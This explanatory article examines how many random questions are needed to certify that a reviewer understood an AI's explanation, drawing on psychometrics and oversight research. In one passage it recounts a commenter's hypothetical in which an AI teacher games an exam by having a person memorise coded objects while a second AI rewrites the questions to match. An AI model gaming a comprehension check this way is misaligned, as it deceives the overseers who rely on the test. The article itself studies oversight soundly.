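# Can a few random questions certify that a person understood an AI's explanation?

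## What does it mean to certify understanding with a random question?

A tester can use random questions to check whether someone has understood an explanation that covers more than there is time to ask about. The tester picks one or a few questions at random from a large collection and treats the answers as a sample of how the person would have done on the rest. Schools, licensing boards and national surveys of pupils have long relied on this reasoning. More recently, researchers have applied it to testing whether a person followed an explanation written by an AI system.

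Suppose Ana reviews software for a hospital. An AI system, the explainer, has changed the program that calculates drug doses and written an explanation of the change, which Ana reads. The hospital has 2,000 four-option questions about the change, on ten topics. Twenty of them are about the safety limit, the highest dose the program can issue. A computer picks one question at random, Ana answers it correctly, and the hospital records that she has understood the change.

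We don't know how much Ana has understood, but she could be either of two imaginary readers. A well-informed reader knows the answers to 90% of the 2,000 questions, or 1,800, and a partial reader knows 60%, or 1,200. Both guess when they don't know, and with four options a blind guess is right one time in four (the *guessing rate*). If asked all 2,000 questions, the well-informed reader would get about 1,850 right (92.5%), which is the 1,800 she knows plus a quarter of the other 200. The partial reader would get about 1,400 right (70%). Asking Ana every question would show which one she is, but at a minute per question that would take more than 33 hours.

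Drawing a question at random is attractive because Ana cannot know which one will come up. With a fixed quiz of ten questions, she could prepare just those ten answers, or the explainer could prepare them for her. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, which proposes a way to reward an AI for teaching people well, Stuart Armstrong (2017) considers a list of billions of questions. Nobody could memorise that many answers, so a person who can handle whichever question comes up most plausibly has some process for working answers out, and the test only has to ask one. However, Ana needs to be ready for every question only if she wants to be sure of passing. She could pass with partial understanding, since the partial reader gets seven draws in ten right.

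The question is urgent in late 2026 because people now approve a lot of work they did not write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). At Anthropic, the share written by its model Claude passed 80% in May, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, and was 90% in November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Approval is weak evidence of understanding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing the tool's permission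 requests with an automated check, reports that users approve 97% of those requests. It also reports that when a research vendor slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, they caught it 13.6% of the time. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may do better on real projects.

### What the certificate states

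Understanding is always of something in particular, such as arithmetic or magnetism, and we expect different things of a tenth-grader and a Fields medallist. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) built a formal definition from that observation in *Understanding Understanding*. They describe a subject by a set of questions with a probability distribution over them, a set of possible answers (including "I don't know"), and a rule that scores each answer from 0 to 1.

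Ana's *domain* is a set of questions covering everything a reviewer should have understood about the dosing change, with a rule for how often each one comes up. A nurse who will only operate the program would have a different domain. The rule matters as much as the questions because it can weight them by importance, difficulty, or how often the situation arises on the ward. If all 2,000 questions have the same chance, one draw in a hundred will concern the safety limit. The hospital could raise that to one in five by changing the weights, without adding questions.

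The *question pool* is the list of 2,000 questions the hospital actually draws from or, in other settings, a program that generates questions. It may cover the domain badly. If the people who wrote it never thought about patients whose weight is missing from the record, the hospital can't find out whether Ana has thought about them, however many questions it draws. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the set of questions as given, but they do mention a version of this worry, that question writers leave out whatever seems too obvious to ask. They also want the set to include natural rephrasings of each question, so that nobody can pass by recognising the wording.

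A *probe question* is a question drawn at random from the pool and put to the person. The *domain score* is the share of the pool she would answer correctly if asked every question in it, which is 92.5% for the well-informed reader and 70% for the partial one. The score includes lucky guesses, so it is higher than the share she knows. The *cut score* is the lowest domain score that counts as having understood. Somebody has to choose it, because no theorem determines it. Suppose the hospital chooses 80%.

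The *certificate* is then the statement, made after the probe questions, that Ana's domain score reaches the cut score. It is a claim about 2,000 questions based on her answers to one or a few, so the hospital can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* occurs when the partial reader happens to draw a question she can answer and the hospital certifies her. A *false fail* occurs when the well-informed reader draws one of the few questions she gets wrong and the hospital turns her away. After a false fail, Ana has to spend another hour with the explanation, while a false pass may let a dosing error reach patients.

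### Evidence about whom?

So far we have treated the right answer as evidence about Ana. People also treat such answers as evidence about the explainer or about a whole group of readers, and the same answer can be strong evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another.

Suppose Ana has worked with the dosing program for years and could have answered 1,700 of the questions before reading the explanation. Her certificate may be sound even though the explainer added little to what she knew. A single score after reading is therefore not enough to judge the explainer. The hospital would also need to know how Ana, or people like her, would have done without the explanation.

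Asking each reviewer in a group one random question can give an estimate of the group's average domain score, but it can't show how many reviewers fall below the cut score, or which ones. Suppose 90 reviewers each answer one question and 72 get it right. The hospital can reasonably put the average domain score near 80%. But it would expect 72 right answers if all 90 reviewers stood at exactly 80%, and also if 40 of them were well informed and 50 partial (37 right answers from the well informed and 35 from the partial). In the second case, more than half the group falls below the cut score.

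### Understanding an explanation that is false

Ana can understand an explanation perfectly and still come away believing something untrue. Imagine the explainer wrote that the program limits the total dose a patient receives in a day, when it actually limits each order separately, so two orders can add up to twice the limit. The meaning of Ana's test result depends on whether the question writers took their answers from the explanation or from the code. If they used the explanation, she passes, and the certificate shows that she learned a mistake. If they used the code, she gets the questions about the limit wrong because of the explainer's error, even though she understood every sentence.

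Conversely, a true statement can leave the reader no wiser. In Armstrong's example, an AI promises that a strategy will lower the incidence of cancer but doesn't mention that this is because everyone will be dead. Other true statements are too technical for any human to understand. Whether the explanation is accurate and whether Ana understood it therefore need separate checks, and passing one is no evidence of passing the other. Bodkin and colleagues make the same distinction when they propose auditing a development team's understanding alongside safety tests of what the team built.

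### Is answering the questions the same as understanding?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think a person understands a subject if her answers to a set of questions about it meet two conditions. Her average score over the whole set must reach a passing grade, for example 0.7, and she must almost never give a "ridiculous" answer, meaning one so bad that it scores zero. If q is a question drawn from the set and S(q) is the score of her answer, the conditions are E[S(q)] ≥ PG and P(S(q) = 0) ≤ RID, where PG is the passing grade and RID is a very small probability, such as 0.001.

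The second condition can fail a reader for a few ridiculous answers that would barely change her average. In Ana's pool of 2,000 questions, 0.001 is two questions. If the hospital classed every wrong answer about the safety limit as ridiculous, a reader who would miss three of the 20 questions about it would fail, however well she did on the rest. Missing all 20 would lower her average by only one percentage point.

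They draw on philosophical pragmatism to argue that this is a definition as well as a test. Charles Peirce held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. On this view, if two people would answer every question about the dosing change equally well, there is no further fact about which of them really understands it. One objection is that someone might understand a subject and still be unable to answer questions about it. They reply that a person who can't solve any addition problem doesn't understand arithmetic. Armstrong makes the weaker claim that passing exams is a necessary part of understanding, which leaves open whether it is enough.

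The objection is that correct answers can come without understanding. Its most famous form is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to give perfect replies to Chinese questions. The educators Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe distinguish understanding from the ability to "know the right answer when prompted", and Benjamin Bloom and colleagues wrote in 1956 that doing something correctly is not by itself evidence of understanding. Christopher Potts and colleagues added in 2021 that tests are open to manipulation and to over-fitting, where the learner adapts to the test instead of the subject.

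A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* described how an AI teacher might manipulate the exam. The AI compresses the useful information into a short code and has the person memorise it as a series of imagined objects. A second AI, which is supposed to put each exam question into plain words, turns a question about proteins into one about whether the third object is a warm colour. The person answers correctly without having learned anything about proteins. Armstrong conceded that this could work, though it would be brittle. He did not know whether memorised data would beat something closer to understanding once the list of questions exceeded a billion.

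How much correct answers show about understanding depends largely on the size and variety of the question pool. If the pool is huge and varied, memorizing answers stops working, and it becomes hard to say how being able to answer every question differs from understanding. Ana won't memorize the 2,000 answers in her pool in an afternoon, but if the correct option tends to be the longest, a reader who notices the pattern can score well without reading the explanation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could fairly reply that such a pool is a bad sample of the domain, since proper rephrasing would break the pattern.

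That reply doesn't address Wiggins and McTighe's worry about prompting. When Ana sees a question with four options, she already knows there is something to decide. In her job, she has to notice without being asked that a line of code gets around the safety limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that they leave out behaviour other than answering questions, but for a reviewer, some of that behaviour is essential to the job.

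### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

One proposal starts from the reviewer's job rather than the questions. In a position paper, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) define the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold* as the least a person must understand, in a given field and role, for their oversight of an AI to remain meaningful. They argue that people below this threshold keep approving things but can no longer step in when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can independently see what happens in it.

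Lin and colleagues divide the threshold into three capacities. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in fluent prose. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognize when the evidence is too weak to continue and someone should stop the work or escalate it. They want periodic, light checks of all three, taken without AI help, because a reviewer who relies on the explainer during the test hasn't shown that she could do the work without it. One of their suggestions for software is to plant a bug and ask the person to diagnose it.

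Lin and colleagues also insist that strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another, so a single average can hide a disqualifying failure. Suppose 200 of Ana's 2,000 questions dealt with when to stop and escalate. A reader who got all of those wrong and the rest right would have a domain score of 90%, well above the hospital's cut score. By Lin and colleagues' standard, that reader would be unfit to sign off the change. A certificate that met their standard would need a separate cut score for each capacity, and enough probe questions on each capacity to support that score.

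Lin and colleagues do not say how high those cut scores should be or how many questions that would take. They call the threshold "abstract by design", so that each field can fill in its own version, and they leave a precise account of what counts as understanding for oversight to future work. They base their claim that oversight tends to collapse at some point, rather than just getting gradually worse, on argument and earlier research on automation, and they do not report measuring where the collapse comes. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal includes no binding gate, a rule that stops work when people fail the check. Ana's hospital could adopt the threshold and still have no grounds for setting its cut score at 80% rather than 70% or 95%.

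## How much does one right answer prove, and how many would be enough?

Ana's certificate rests on one right answer, so how much it proves depends on how often a reader who fell short would also have answered correctly. Suppose a reader's domain score is p. The computer picks each question at random, so her chance of getting one right is p, and her chance of getting n right in a row is p^n. Her chance of getting exactly k right out of n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. This is the binomial model, which also describes how often a biased coin lands heads.

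The calculation holds even though some of the 2,000 questions are much harder than others, because the domain score averages over all of them and every draw comes from the same pool. Difficulty would matter if the hospital gave all its reviewers the same ten questions, since an unusually hard set would lower everyone's score together. The calculation does assume that the answers are independent. If the wording of one question gives away the answer to another, ten right answers are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The calculation also allows the computer to draw the same question twice, which a real test would avoid, but with 2,000 questions and a short test this hardly changes the numbers.

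### What a perfect run rules out

Suppose Ana answers all n questions correctly. By the usual convention, we rule out a domain score p if a reader with that score would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same. The 95% lower bound is the lowest score we can't rule out, where p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

After one right answer the bound is 0.05. A reader who would get only 5% of the pool right still passes a one-question test one time in twenty, so the hospital can't rule out that Ana is such a reader. Five right answers raise the bound to 0.55 and ten raise it to 0.74, still below the hospital's cut score of 80%. Ana would need 14 right answers in a row to clear that score, 29 to clear 90%, and 299 to clear 99%. After a long run of n right answers, the bound is about 1 − 3/n, so reducing the share of the pool she could get wrong to a tenth takes about ten times as many questions.

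### Taking out the guesses

A domain score includes lucky guesses, which is a problem if the hospital wants to say how much Ana knows. Wilcox (1980), in *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test*, says testers must choose what to measure before they can work out a test length. They may want to measure the chance that a person answers a typical question correctly, the share of skills the person has acquired, or the person's position on an ability scale of the kind used in item response theory.

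If Ana knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, her domain score is p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75. The hospital's cut score of 80% corresponds to knowing about 73% of the answers. Knowing 90% gives a domain score of 0.925, so certifying that Ana knows 90% takes 39 right answers in a row instead of 29.

| Right answers in a row | 95% lower bound on domain score | 95% lower bound on share known |
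|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 65% |
| 14 | 81% | 74% |
| 29 | 90% | 87% |
| 39 | 93% | 90% |
| 299 | 99% | 99% |

Someone who knows nothing and guesses at two questions will still get both right one time in sixteen.

Schools can correct for guessing on a four-option test by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, which cancels the expected gain from blind guesses. This doesn't help here, because a reader who gets every question right loses no points, so someone who is asked one question and guesses correctly still scores 100%.

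The figure of 39 also assumes that Ana guesses blindly, but she may know enough to rule out some of the options. If she could always rule out two of the four, her guessing rate would be one half. Knowing 90% would then give a domain score of 95%, and certifying it would take 59 right answers in a row. Badly written wrong options can thus make the test half as long again. Questions without options would reduce the number to about 29, but someone would have to mark the answers.

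### Turning away people who understood

Requiring a long run of correct answers protects the hospital against false passes but also fails many good readers. If the hospital demands ten right out of ten, the partial reader, who knows 60% and has a domain score of 0.70, passes with probability 0.70^10, or about 3%. The well-informed reader, who knows 90%, passes with probability 0.925^10, or about 46%, so the hospital would refuse her more than half the time.

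Demanding 39 out of 39 is worse still for her. That rule is meant to exclude anyone who knows less than 90%, but a reader who knows exactly 90% passes it only about 5% of the time. A reader needs a domain score above 98% to have an even chance of passing, so the hospital would in effect be requiring near-perfect knowledge to certify good knowledge.

Allowing a few mistakes helps, as long as the test is long enough to afford them:

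| Questions | Right answers required | Partial reader passes | Well-informed reader fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 3% |
| 14 | 14 | 0.7% | 66% |
| 33 | 28 | 4% | 3% |

With ten questions, the hospital can reduce one error rate only by raising the other. Keeping both below 5% takes 33 questions, about half an hour of Ana's time, and those rates apply only to these two readers. Someone with a domain score of 78% is also below the cut score but would pass much more often than the partial reader.

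### What the hospital believed beforehand

The hospital probably cares more about how likely Ana is to be the well-informed reader now that she has passed. That depends on how likely it was before the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she is the well-informed reader after an answer are the odds before it multiplied by the well-informed reader's probability of giving that answer, divided by the other reader's. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.925/0.70, or about 1.32.

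If the hospital starts with a 50% probability that Ana is well informed, one right answer raises it to 57%. Five in a row raise it to about 80%, and ten to about 94%.

A wrong answer is much stronger evidence than a right one. The well-informed reader gets 7.5% of questions wrong and the partial reader 30%, so a single mistake divides the odds that someone is well informed by four. That almost exactly cancels out five right answers. If Ana gets nine out of ten, the probability that she is well informed is about 75%, which is lower than if she had gotten five out of five.

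Now suppose that only one reviewer in five is well informed, perhaps because the explanation is long and people read it late in the day. One right answer raises the probability that a reviewer is well informed from 20% to 25%, five raise it to 50%, and ten raise it to 80%. If 100 such reviewers, 20 well informed and 80 partial readers, face the ten-out-of-ten rule, about nine of the well informed and two of the partial readers pass. Roughly one certificate in five is therefore false, even though a partial reader has only a 3% chance of getting one. If four in five reviewers were well informed, ten right answers would raise the probability to over 98%, but it would already have been 80% before the hospital asked any questions.

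Real readers have more than two levels of knowledge. If the hospital thinks every level from nothing to everything is equally likely, there is a 27% chance before the test that Ana's domain score reaches 80%. One right answer raises this chance to 38%, five raise it to 74%, and ten raise it to 91%. The result for ten answers is close to the two-reader figure. The result for one answer is well below it, because after one answer the chance still depends mostly on the starting assumption.

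A hospital may have no good basis for any starting assumption about its reviewers. *On False-Positive and False-Negative Decisions with a Mastery Test* (Wilcox, 1979) gives upper and lower limits on both kinds of error that hold however ability is spread among the people taking the test, and shows how to choose a test length from them. These limits are safer than a guess about the reviewers, but they don't use anything the hospital does know about them.

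### Test lengths for mastery tests

Education researchers worked on the same problem in the 1970s, when schools began to teach in small units and had to decide whether each pupil was ready for the next one. Millman (1973), in *Passing Scores and Test Lengths for Domain-Referenced Measures*, applied the binomial model to this problem. According to Eignor (1979), in *Psychometric and methodological contributions to criterion-referenced testing technology*, the method calculates, for a pupil with a given domain score, the chance of a wrong decision at each combination of test length and pass mark. The tester then picks a combination with an acceptable error rate.

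One difficulty is that the tester doesn't know the pupil's domain score, which is the reason for giving the test. Eignor reports that Melvin Novick and Charles Lewis pointed out another in 1974: some changes to the test's length or pass mark reduce errors for people above the cut score but increase them for people below it. To choose the length and pass mark well, the tester therefore needs some idea of how many people are on each side and how much worse one error is than the other. Novick and Lewis proposed the Bayesian calculation instead and published tables that let testers vary both assumptions.

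The relative seriousness of the errors can change the length of a test considerably. Suppose the hospital regards a false pass as ten times as bad as a false fail. It should certify Ana only when the odds that she is the well-informed reader exceed ten to one. That takes nine right answers in a row if the odds start even, and 14 if only one reviewer in five is well informed.

Another way round the unknown domain score is to stop worrying about people near the cut score. No practical test can reliably classify a reader whose domain score is 79.9% or 80.1%, and it hardly matters which way the decision goes. Fhanér proposed in 1974 that testers mark out an *indifference zone* around the cut score and control the errors only for people outside it. Wilcox (1976), in *A Note on the Length and Passing Score of a Mastery Test*, connected this idea to Millman's method and described a search that always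 finds the right length. de Gruijter (1985), in *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, sets out the search step by step:

1. Choose the highest domain score that clearly counts as failing, the lowest that clearly counts as passing, and the largest error rate you will accept.
2. Start with a short test. For every possible pass mark, work out the chance that someone at the failing score passes and the chance that someone at the passing score fails.
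3. If some pass mark keeps both chances within the limit, stop. Otherwise add a question and try again.

This gives 33 questions for Ana if we put the partial and well-informed readers at the edges of the zone and set the limit at 5%.

de Gruijter works through an example with domain scores of 65% and 85%. An eight-question test with a pass mark of seven passes the weaker person 17% of the time and fails the stronger one 34% of the time. It takes 19 questions, with a pass mark of 15, to bring both errors down to 17% or less. Adding questions doesn't always help in the short run, because the pass mark has to be a whole number. With nine questions and the same pass mark of seven, the weaker person's chance of passing doubles to 34%.

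Drawing a fixed proportion of the questions from each topic does little to shorten the test. De Gruijter compares this with purely random drawing from a pool of three topics of very different difficulty. On a nine-question test, the two error rates are 31% and 27% with random drawing, and 30% and 26% with fixed proportions.

The tests in this literature are often short because the standards behind them are lenient. Wilcox's tables, as Eignor describes them, use cut scores from 70% to 85%, zones that extend 5 or 10 points on each side, and a 75% chance of a correct decision at the edges of the zone. With a cut score of 80% and a zone from 70% to 90%, the shortest test that meets this standard has nine questions and a pass mark of eight. Ana's hospital could easily ask nine questions, but it would be accepting false passes for up to one in four readers at the 70% edge.

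Narrowing the zone requires a much longer test. If the zone runs from 75% to 85%, the same lenient standard takes 33 questions with a pass mark of 27. Halving the zone's width has nearly quadrupled the number of questions. This pattern is general because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. *What is the "Right" Test Length?*, a guide from the field of item response theory, gives the same rule, that halving the error takes four times as many questions.

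Stricter standards require longer tests than schools would accept. Hsu, in a 1977 paper that Eignor discusses, wanted two separate tests to agree at least 80% of the time on whether a person had passed, even for people at the edges of a zone from 67% to 80%. Meeting that standard took 64 questions. Eignor thought teachers were very unlikely to write a test that long for a single learning objective.

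### Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure

The calculations so far treat every wrong answer alike. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also limit how often answers can be ridiculous, so they have to estimate two quantities from a random sample of questions. The average score must reach the passing grade PG, and the probability of a ridiculous answer must not exceed RID.

They do this with *Chernoff bounds*, which limit how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. The bounds use a measure of how badly a true rate y fits an observed rate x:

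d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

This is zero when x and y are equal and grows as they move apart. For n questions and an accepted risk of error δ, the plausible values of y are those for which d(x, y) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. Call the lowest of them L and the highest U. The tester then has three possible verdicts:

- The person understands if L for the average score is at least PG and U for the share of ridiculous answers is at most RID.
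- The person does not understand if U for the average score is below PG or L for the share of ridiculous answers is above RID. Either finding is enough for this verdict, so there are two chances to be wrong, and the tester uses δ/2 for each.
- Otherwise, the tester draws no conclusion and needs more questions.

If a reader answers every question correctly, x is 1 and the lower limit is δ^(1/n). With δ at 0.05, this matches the 0.05^(1/n) from the binomial model. If the reader makes mistakes, the Chernoff limits are more cautious than an exact binomial calculation. For nine right answers out of ten, the Chernoff lower limit is 0.55 and the binomial one is 0.61, but the Chernoff limits remain valid when answers can earn partial credit.

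Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate the limits for tests of different lengths, with δ at 0.05:

| Questions | Plausible true average after scoring 0.9 | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers after giving none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 to 0.999 | 0.259 |
| 100 | 0.811 to 0.962 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 to 0.924 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 to 0.908 | 0.0003 |

If Ana scores 0.9 on ten questions, a hospital with a passing grade of 0.8 can't draw a conclusion. If she scores 0.9 on 100, she passes on average score, because the lower limit on that average is just above 0.8.

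The limit on ridiculous answers is much harder to check. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set it so that a person who meets it has at least a 95% chance of answering 100 random questions without saying anything ridiculous. This makes the limit, RID, about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000. Establishing so low a rate takes nearly 6,000 answers without a ridiculous one, and the shortest test in their table that is long enough has 10,000 questions. Three ridiculous answers in that test would leave it unclear whether the person meets the limit. It takes fewer questions to reject someone who does badly. If 1% of a person's answers are ridiculous, 1,000 questions are enough, though 100 are not.

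At such low rates, the simpler and better-known Hoeffding bound would need millions of questions to do what the Chernoff bound does with fewer than 10,000. The difference arises because Hoeffding's bound doesn't account for how little averages near 0 or 1 vary.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude from these figures that, as a rule of thumb, 1,000 questions are often enough to assess the average score, and 10,000 are often appropriate for the rate of ridiculous answers. With 1,000 questions, a score of 0.9 can be estimated to within about two and a half points on either side. The 33 questions that separate Ana's two readers are enough only to tell apart two readers whose domain scores differ by more than 20 points. A hospital that is willing to leave borderline readers to chance doesn't need 1,000 questions to compare Ana with a cut score.

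Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that a verdict from their procedure is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the ten-out-of-ten rule, this probability applies to a given person before she answers any questions. If very few of the people tested understand the subject, a large share of the hospital's certificates can still be false.

The number of questions the procedure requires also doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so it uses more than necessary when the pool is small. Ana's hospital has only 2,000 questions, so a test of 10,000 would ask each one five times on average. Suppose the hospital never repeats a question and allows at most two ridiculous answers in the whole pool. To be 95% sure of detecting a reader who would give three, it would have to ask about 1,260 questions, which would take 21 hours at a minute each.

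Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that no school test could be as long as their rule requires. A long test is less of a burden for a machine, but paying people to judge the answers is still expensive. At $10 an answer, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the system changes. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations along with the answers, since a sound method for one question is evidence about many similar ones. A hospital that keeps to short questions can still save some of Ana's time by stopping as soon as her answers are enough to decide whether she passes.

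## Would people who pass a short test pass it again with other questions?

If Ana passes today, the hospital hopes she would also have passed with other questions drawn from the same 2,000. In a group where half the reviewers are well informed (with a domain score of 92.5%) and half are partial readers (70%), about 81% pass a one-question test. If those who passed get another random question, about 83% of them pass again. Reviewers picked without a first test would do nearly as well, since about 81% of them would pass that question.

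| Test | Share of the group that passes | Share of those who would pass again with new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 81% | 83% |
| 5 questions, all right | 42% | 58% |
| 10 questions, 9 right | 49% | 73% |
| 33 questions, 28 right | 50% | 93% |

The last column means little unless it is compared with the middle one. Only 58% of the people who pass the five-question test would pass another like it, but that is well above the whole group's pass rate of 42%. With one question, the two figures are almost the same, so the first result hardly helps to predict the second.

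### A test as a sample of questions

Psychologists study this problem with *domain-sampling theory*, which treats a test as a random sample from a large set of questions. Robert Tryon gave an influential account of it in 1957, and later generations learned it from Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. The terms "behavior domain" and "universe of content" are a little older, and McDonald, in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, traces their most extensive use to Louis Guttman's papers of the 1950s. For most psychological tests the full set of questions is imaginary, and Jane Loevinger objected that nobody can draw a random sample from questions that haven't been written. Ana's hospital has an actual list of questions, so it can draw a random sample from it.

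Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, distinguishes two averages. One is the score a person would average if she could take the same test repeatedly without remembering it. The other is her average over all the tests that a tester could have drawn. Ana's domain score is the second kind, so the error in her score on any one test includes both her slips and the chance selection of questions.

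The theory uses the average correlation between questions, r, to predict how closely two tests will agree. This number is zero if getting one question right doesn't change a person's chance of getting another right, and one if each person gets either every question right or every question wrong. To keep the algebra simple, we rescale the answers so that every question has a variance of 1 (variance measures how much people's scores differ). The total score on n questions then has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r. The first term is the sum of the questions' own variances, and the second is the sum of the correlations over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different questions.

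Now draw n new questions for a second test. Each question in one test pairs with all n questions in the other, so the two totals have a covariance of n²r. Dividing this by the variance of a total gives the correlation between the two tests:

R = n²r / (n + n(n − 1)r) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. R is the test's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people.

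| Average correlation between questions | Reliability of 1 question | Of 5 | Of 10 | Questions needed for 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 76 | 171 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 23 | 51 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 | 21 |

Many testers treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for an important decision about a person. If the average correlation between questions is 0.15, a ten-question test falls well short of that. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 then takes more additional questions than it took to reach 0.80.

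Testers rarely give everyone two tests to find the reliability. They usually estimate it from one test with *coefficient alpha*, which Lee Cronbach made popular in 1951:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score)

If people's answers to different questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the question variances, and alpha is zero. The more strongly the answers correlate, the larger the variance of the total and the higher the alpha. When all the questions have the same variance, alpha equals the Spearman–Brown figure. Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, criticises how researchers use alpha. It is a lower bound on reliability, and often a poor one compared with others that have existed for decades. A high alpha doesn't show that the questions all measure the same thing, although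 textbooks still present it that way.

A hospital that asks each reviewer one question can't calculate alpha, because n − 1 is zero. It would have to ask at least some of them two or more questions.

### How strongly real questions correlate

Testers publish reliabilities more often than average correlations, but the formula can be rearranged to give the average correlation: r = R / (n − (n − 1)R). *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing one type of clinical judgement test, gives alpha values above 0.75 for tests of 60 questions on 20 cases. An alpha of 0.75 implies an average correlation of about 0.05. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) notes that multiple-choice science tests typically need 40 questions to be reliable. If "reliable" means a reliability between 0.80 and 0.90, the average correlation is between 0.09 and 0.18.

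Scores on whole cases, each with several questions, can correlate more strongly with each other than scores on single questions do. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* reports an average correlation of 0.30 between cases in an 11-case examination on diagnosing cerebral palsy, which had an alpha of 0.82.

The figure of 0.15 is therefore plausible for Ana's questions but may be too high for single questions with four options, because guessing lowers the correlation. In the group with equal numbers of well-informed and partial readers, the correlation is only 0.08. It also depends on who takes the test. The same questions will produce higher correlations in a group that ranges from novices to experts than in a group of experienced reviewers.

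### Low reliability with correct certificates

The hospital wants to know whether each reviewer reaches 80%, but reliability measures how well a test tells reviewers apart. If the explanation were so clear that every reviewer had a domain score between 90% and 95%, with all scores in that range equally common, the 33-question test would have a reliability of only 0.09, because nearly all the differences in test scores would come from luck. Yet every certificate would be correct, and the test would turn away only about 4% of the reviewers.

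Conversely, the same test has a reliability of 0.75 in the mixed group of well-informed and partial readers, which is below the usual minimum, but it misjudges fewer than one in twenty of each kind. It makes few mistakes because none of these readers is close to the cut score. A test with higher reliability could make more mistakes in a group with many people at 78% or 82%.

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, separates the sources of error that a single reliability figure combines. Researchers have the same people do several tasks, sometimes for several raters or on several days, and divide the variance of the scores into parts. One part comes from some people doing better than others overall, and another from some tasks being harder for everyone. Another, the *person-by-task interaction*, arises because different people are good at different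 tasks. Researchers can use the sizes of these parts to predict the reliability of a test with any number of tasks.

What counts as error depends on the decision. If all reviewers answered the same questions and the hospital wanted only to rank them, a hard question would lower everyone's score and leave the ranking alone. If each reviewer gets her own draw, someone who happens to draw hard questions is at a disadvantage. Write σ²p for the variance between people, σ²t for the variance in task difficulty and σ²pt for the interaction, including any unexplained error. The coefficients for n tasks are then:

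- For ranking people who do the same tasks: σ²p / (σ²p + σ²pt/n)
- For comparing people with a fixed standard: σ²p / (σ²p + (σ²t + σ²pt)/n)

Both coefficients still fall to zero when everyone understands equally well. In 1977 Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index for decisions against a cut score, which also takes in the distance between the group's average, μ, and the cut score, c:

Φ(c) = (σ²p + (μ − c)²) / (σ²p + (μ − c)² + (σ²t + σ²pt)/n)

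For the reviewers between 90% and 95%, this index is 0.88 on the 33-question test, whose reliability is 0.09. The index fits the hospital's purpose much better than reliability does, but it does not mean that 88% of the decisions are right. It would be just as high for a group far below the cut score. The hospital also can't use it to judge how sure to be about Ana, whose own domain score may be far from the average.

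### Good at one task, poor at the next

Shavelson and colleagues used generalizability theory to find out why people's scores on practical tasks vary so much. In one study, fifth- and sixth-graders tested which paper towel held the most water, worked out what was inside closed boxes by connecting them to circuits, and ran experiments on where sow bugs prefer to live. In another, sixth-graders solved mathematics problems with physical materials. The researchers also analysed a California science assessment, in which pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations, and two military studies. In one, 26 Navy machinist's mates did 11 jobs in a ship's engine room. In the other, 150 Marine riflemen did 35 tasks, such as giving CPR and setting up a helicopter landing zone.

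| Study | Share of variance from the person-by-task interaction | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marines | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The interaction was the largest source of error in all five studies, while differences between raters hardly mattered. Making the tasks more alike did not remove the interaction. The closed boxes all posed the same kind of puzzle, but different pupils still did well on different boxes.

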